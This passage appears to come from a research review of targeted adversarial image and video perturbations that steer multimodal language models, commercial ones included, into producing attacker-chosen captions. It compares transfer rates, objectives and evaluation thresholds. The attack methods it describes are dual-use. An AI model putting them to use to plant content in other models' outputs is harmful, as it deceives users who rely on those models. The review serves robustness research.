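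No published work appears to test these newer image attacks on video. The universal ones would be the easiest to try, since a researcher could add the same pattern to every frame, as Zhang and colleagues did with X-Transfer. MPCAttack optimises each image separately, so a long video would bring back the per-image computation that generators and universal patterns avoid.

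## Steering captions and answers toward a chosen text

The attacks described so far succeed if a video model's answer gets worse in any way. A targeted attack has to make the model give a particular answer, such as describing a dog when the video shows a bus. Researchers have done this with still images, even on commercial models they could not inspect. For video language models, the main published evidence is one illustrated example, in which the attacker had full access to the model.

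### Why a chosen answer is harder to transfer

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because fewer changes to a model's features produce a chosen answer than spoil the correct one. Suppose a perturbation to a video of a bus moves the surrogate's features a distance d, straight towards those of a dog. The target model's features are related but not identical, so the same perturbation moves them in a somewhat different direction. If that direction is off by 60 degrees, only half the movement (d · cos 60°) brings them closer to a dog, and at 90 degrees none of it does. An untargeted attack loses much less of its effect, because features that move sideways still move away from the bus. In a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for these vectors, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A targeted attack that overfits to its surrogate may therefore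 move another model's features almost no closer to the target.

A direction that represents "dog" in three encoders is more likely to represent it in a fourth. Tests with different numbers of surrogates are consistent with this. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* introduces FRA-Attack, which normally uses three CLIP encoders. With all three, it steered the descriptions of 44.5 per cent of images on GPT-5.4, 76.8 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. With one encoder, the rates fell to 6, 23 and 14 per cent.

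FRA-Attack also needs a large perturbation and many steps. In tests on 100 images, its average success on the same three models was 4 per cent at ε = 4, 28 per cent at ε = 8 and 60 per cent at ε = 16. Cutting the number of steps from 300 to 50 lowered success at ε = 16 to 29 per cent. I2V-MLLM uses 50 steps to spoil answers.

### Three objectives

Targeted attacks use three kinds of loss, which require different access and depend on different parts of the target model.

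| Objective | What the attacker needs | What the target model must share with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Match the features of a target image or video | A vision encoder, and a picture or clip of the chosen content | Similar visual features |
| Match the embedding of a target caption | An image encoder with a matching text encoder | Similar visual features, linked to text in a similar way |
| Raise the probability of chosen words | A complete model, including its language model | Similar behaviour from encoder to language model |

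The first objective maximises cos( E(x + δ), E(xₜ) ), where E is the encoder and xₜ the target image. The chosen text affects the attack only by determining which target image to use. An attacker who wants the model to report a dog needs a photograph of a dog. This gives the attacker some control over the subject of the output but little over its wording, because the model generates the description.

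The second objective uses a caption's features instead of a target image's. It reverses I2V-MLLM's caption loss, which makes the frames less similar to the correct caption. The attacker doesn't need a target image, but CLIP's image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of their shared space. A perturbed frame can therefore match the caption "a dog" without having features similar to those of real dog pictures, the kind the target's language model was trained to interpret. This may be why the recent attacks described below use target images.

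The third objective offers the most precise control and minimises the sum of −log P(wₜ | x + δ, Q, preceding words) over the chosen words wₜ. In *Robust CLIP*, white-box attacks at ε = 4 always made LLaVA with plain CLIP output the exact text chosen. The attacks used six texts, each on 25 images, and one of the texts was a line of code for sending an email.

Exact words transfer much less easily. In *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) perturbed 300 photographs so that a surrogate model would describe them with the word "suicide". They set ε to 16, took 1,000 steps and counted a success whenever the word appeared in another model's reply. It never appeared for clean images. With LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, an ordinary attack produced the word in only about 2 per cent of replies from two other versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same type of vision encoder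 but different language models. Sharing an encoder can be enough for an attack to spoil another model's caption, but it is evidently not enough to make that model reliably produce a chosen word.

Cheng and colleagues' own method prints random words on the picture at each step, so that the perturbation has to work despite varied distractions. This raised the two rates to 13 and 10 per cent. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the method averaged 49 per cent on eight models related to BLIP-2, compared with 16 per cent for the ordinary attack.

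### The targeted version of FMM-Attack

Li and colleagues turn FMM-Attack into a targeted attack by changing the signs of two terms and replacing the clean video with a target video as the reference:

minimise λ₁ · ‖M·δ‖₂,₁ + λ₂ · ℓ_video + λ₃ · ℓ_LLM

The attack now pulls both the video features and the language model's hidden state towards their values for the target video. The attacker takes that video from a dataset of captioned clips, so the chosen text is in effect whatever the model says about the clip. Computing ℓ_LLM requires the whole model and a particular question.

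Perturbing only some of the frames hinders a targeted attack more than an untargeted one. If a model averages its features over time and the attack can change 60 of 300 frames, the features of those frames have to move five times as far as the average needs to. An untargeted attack can do damage with a smaller shift in the average, but a targeted attack has to bring it close to a specific point.

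The paper gives one successful example, in which the model's answer about the perturbed video closely resembles its answer about the target, an entirely different video. This shows that a white-box attacker can steer an answer about a video, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports a success rate. The paper's transfer test on VideoChat was untargeted.

### Commercial models and still images

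Much larger tests exist for still images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, from October 2026, introduces IAU-FOA, which matches the features of a target image in five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the image encoder DINOv2, and the small image-and-text model InternVL3-1B. The paper tests it on 1,000 pairs of source and target images, using 300 steps and ε = 16.

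Each target model described both the perturbed image and the target image in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. IAU-FOA succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time on six open models and 75.0 per cent on six commercial ones. The table compares its success rates on five newer commercial models, tested in August 2026, with those of two earlier attacks, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, which concentrates on matching fine details.

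| Target | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA matches the perturbed image to the target image at two levels. It compares one vector for each whole image, and it also groups each image's patch features into ten clusters and pairs the clusters across the two images. Clusters without a close match get less weight, because forcing a match may rely on a similarity that exists only in the surrogate model's features. The attack also varies brightness and colour balance at each step so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values.

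An accompanying theorem shows that a simpler form of this pairing works better than matching every cluster with every other. The theorem assumes that correct pairs push the target model in the right direction and that incorrect pairs do so less. The main uncertainty in any transfer attack is whether the surrogate and target agree in this way, so the measured success rates are better evidence than the theorem.

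Newer models are not consistently harder to steer. IAU-FOA succeeded less often on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5 (69.6 per cent), and less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (82.2 per cent), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6 per cent). *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7.

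Extra reasoning doesn't seem to protect models either. With reasoning turned on, FRA-Attack succeeded 46.1 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 74.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6, both within three percentage points of the rates without it. A likely reason is that the model reasons from features the attack has already changed.

JPEG compression weakened these perturbations only slightly. In a smaller test of IAU-FOA on 100 image pairs, saving the images as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered average success on the six commercial models from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its three-by-three neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent. A targeted perturbation might therefore survive mild re-encoding of a video, although video formats often compress each frame more heavily.

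Tests on 100 pairs can also make an attack look stronger. IAU-FOA, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 all scored about ten points higher on these 100 pairs than on the full 1,000, so the smaller set was probably easier.

### Turning an instruction into a perturbation

DarkLLM, the generator of universal perturbations that Sun and colleagues presented in May 2026, can also produce targeted attacks. The attacker describes in text what the image should look like, such as a pair of stuffed bears. Training still uses the first objective, with a loss that pulls the perturbed image's CLIP features towards those of the photograph each training caption describes. DarkLLM thus learns to turn a caption into a perturbation that imitates the corresponding picture, so the attacker no longer needs the picture.

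Sun and colleagues tested DarkLLM on 100 images with ε at 16. The larger of its two versions succeeded on 67.7 per cent of them with GPT-4o, 58.6 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 60.6 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack, an earlier method that optimises each image separately, succeeded on 86, 63 and 69 per cent. With new, more detailed target captions written by another model, DarkLLM's success rates on five commercial models were between 57 and 68 per cent, so it does not depend on wording from its training data.

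These rates count any similarity above 0.3 as a success, whereas IAU-FOA's require at least 0.5. On the judge's scale, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. DarkLLM's average similarity on Gemini 3 Flash was 0.23. If 60.6 per cent of the images scored at least 0.3, they contributed at least 0.18 to that average, so little more than a quarter of the images could have reached 0.5. DarkLLM often moves the description in the intended direction but much less often makes the model describe the chosen subject.

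All of DarkLLM's experiments used still images and image models. Sun and colleagues mention video understanding only as an area for future research.

### A planted caption or a change of topic

Suppose the chosen caption is "a brown dog chewing a red toy on a sofa". If the model replies with that sentence, the attack has produced the full caption. The reply "a dog lying on the grass" matches only the subject, and "an animal outdoors" matches only the theme. If the model outputs a row of sixes, the attack has disrupted it without steering it. Much of the difference between published success rates comes from how close a match researchers require to count an attack as successful.

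FRA-Attack's results show how much the threshold matters. The table gives success rates for the same perturbed images at two thresholds.

| Target | M-Attack, above 0.3 | M-Attack, above 0.5 | FRA-Attack, above 0.3 | FRA-Attack, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 23.4% | 75.4% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 26.8% | 84.4% | 50.8% |

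FRA-Attack's measured success on Claude Opus 4.6 depends on how similar the descriptions must be to count as a match. It succeeds almost always at a looser threshold, but only 12.1 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.9, where the descriptions have to be nearly identical in meaning.

The judge's instructions are also lenient. The version that Sun and colleagues published tells the judge to ignore fine details and to give a high score when one description contains extra information that does not contradict the other. A caption that mentions both the original bus and the planted dog could count as a success. The judge compares the model's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image, and is not given the text the attacker wanted.

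Two descriptions can also resemble each other by chance. In the FRA-Attack paper, four older attacks succeeded on at most 2 per cent of images with almost every model, but on 9 to 16 per cent with the open model Gemma 3 27B. Perturbations that fail on most other models probably don't control Gemma, so its descriptions may get higher scores regardless of the attack. FRA-Attack's own 28 per cent on Gemma is less impressive given these results. Comparing descriptions of the clean images with the same targets would show how much of each success rate is due to chance.

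AnyAttack, one of the four older attacks, has very different results in different papers. With a threshold of 0.3 on Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time in the DarkLLM tests but 4 per cent in the FRA-Attack tests. The judge is unlikely to be the cause, because the two papers nearly agree on M-Attack, at 69 and 67 per cent. The papers may have used different versions of AnyAttack. Sun and colleagues tried several, and one trained with a different loss reached only 8 per cent.

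Keyword matching avoids the judge, but it can count descriptions that deny the target's content. FRA-Attack's tests also count how often a description contains any, most or all of the target's keywords. "There is no dog in this picture" would pass the "any" test for the keyword "dog". Every method's rate falls as the rule becomes stricter. The count by Cheng and colleagues could likewise include replies that deny the chosen word, although the word's absence from the clean replies rules out accidental matches. For a second target word, "unknown", they measured only how far the description had moved from the original picture, which shows disruption but not whether the model produced the word.

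*VisInject* (2026) uses a language model to rate separately how far the answer departs from the one given for the clean image, from not at all to completely, and whether the chosen phrase appears. A close variant, such as "account number" when the target was "card number", counts as a partial match, and a shared theme counts as a weak one. Applied to video, this method would distinguish garbled answers from those that contain the chosen text.

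### New questions, new frames and video

Feature matching does not depend on the question, so its effect might persist when the user asks something else. The third objective is more likely to fail when the question changes, because the attacker optimises the perturbation to produce the chosen words in answer to a particular question. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 100 rewordings of "describe the image". Their method's average success fell only from 49 to 45 per cent on models related to BLIP-2, and from 18 to 17 per cent on five versions of LLaVA.

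However, all 100 rewordings were requests for a description. A model that mentions a dog when asked to describe the picture might still answer correctly when asked what colour the bus is. The IAU-FOA tests used a single captioning prompt, and the FRA-Attack paper leaves question answering and longer conversations to future work.

No comparable test seems to exist for changes in the sampled frames. Li and colleagues had the model sample a random subset of the perturbed frames, but their attack was untargeted. Leaving some frames unperturbed could weaken a targeted attack more than an untargeted one, because each clean frame contains content that contradicts the chosen text. The choice of frames should matter little if the attack steers every frame towards the same picture, but if the chosen text describes a sequence of events, the frames also have to convey the right order.

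Running the 300 steps of the best image attacks on every frame would take a lot of compute. Copying perturbations between frames would take less, but the tests of copying measured only wrong answers, and a copied perturbation might make an answer wrong without making it convey the chosen content.

The larger black-box tests on video did not try to control the models' answers. Even when Zhang and colleagues used AnyAttack, they did not check whether the models described its target images. Tang and colleagues optimised for a chosen text on video models, but with full access to the model.

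Nobody appears to have measured how often a black-box attack can make a video language model give a chosen description or answer. Results on still images make some control plausible, especially over the subject of a description.
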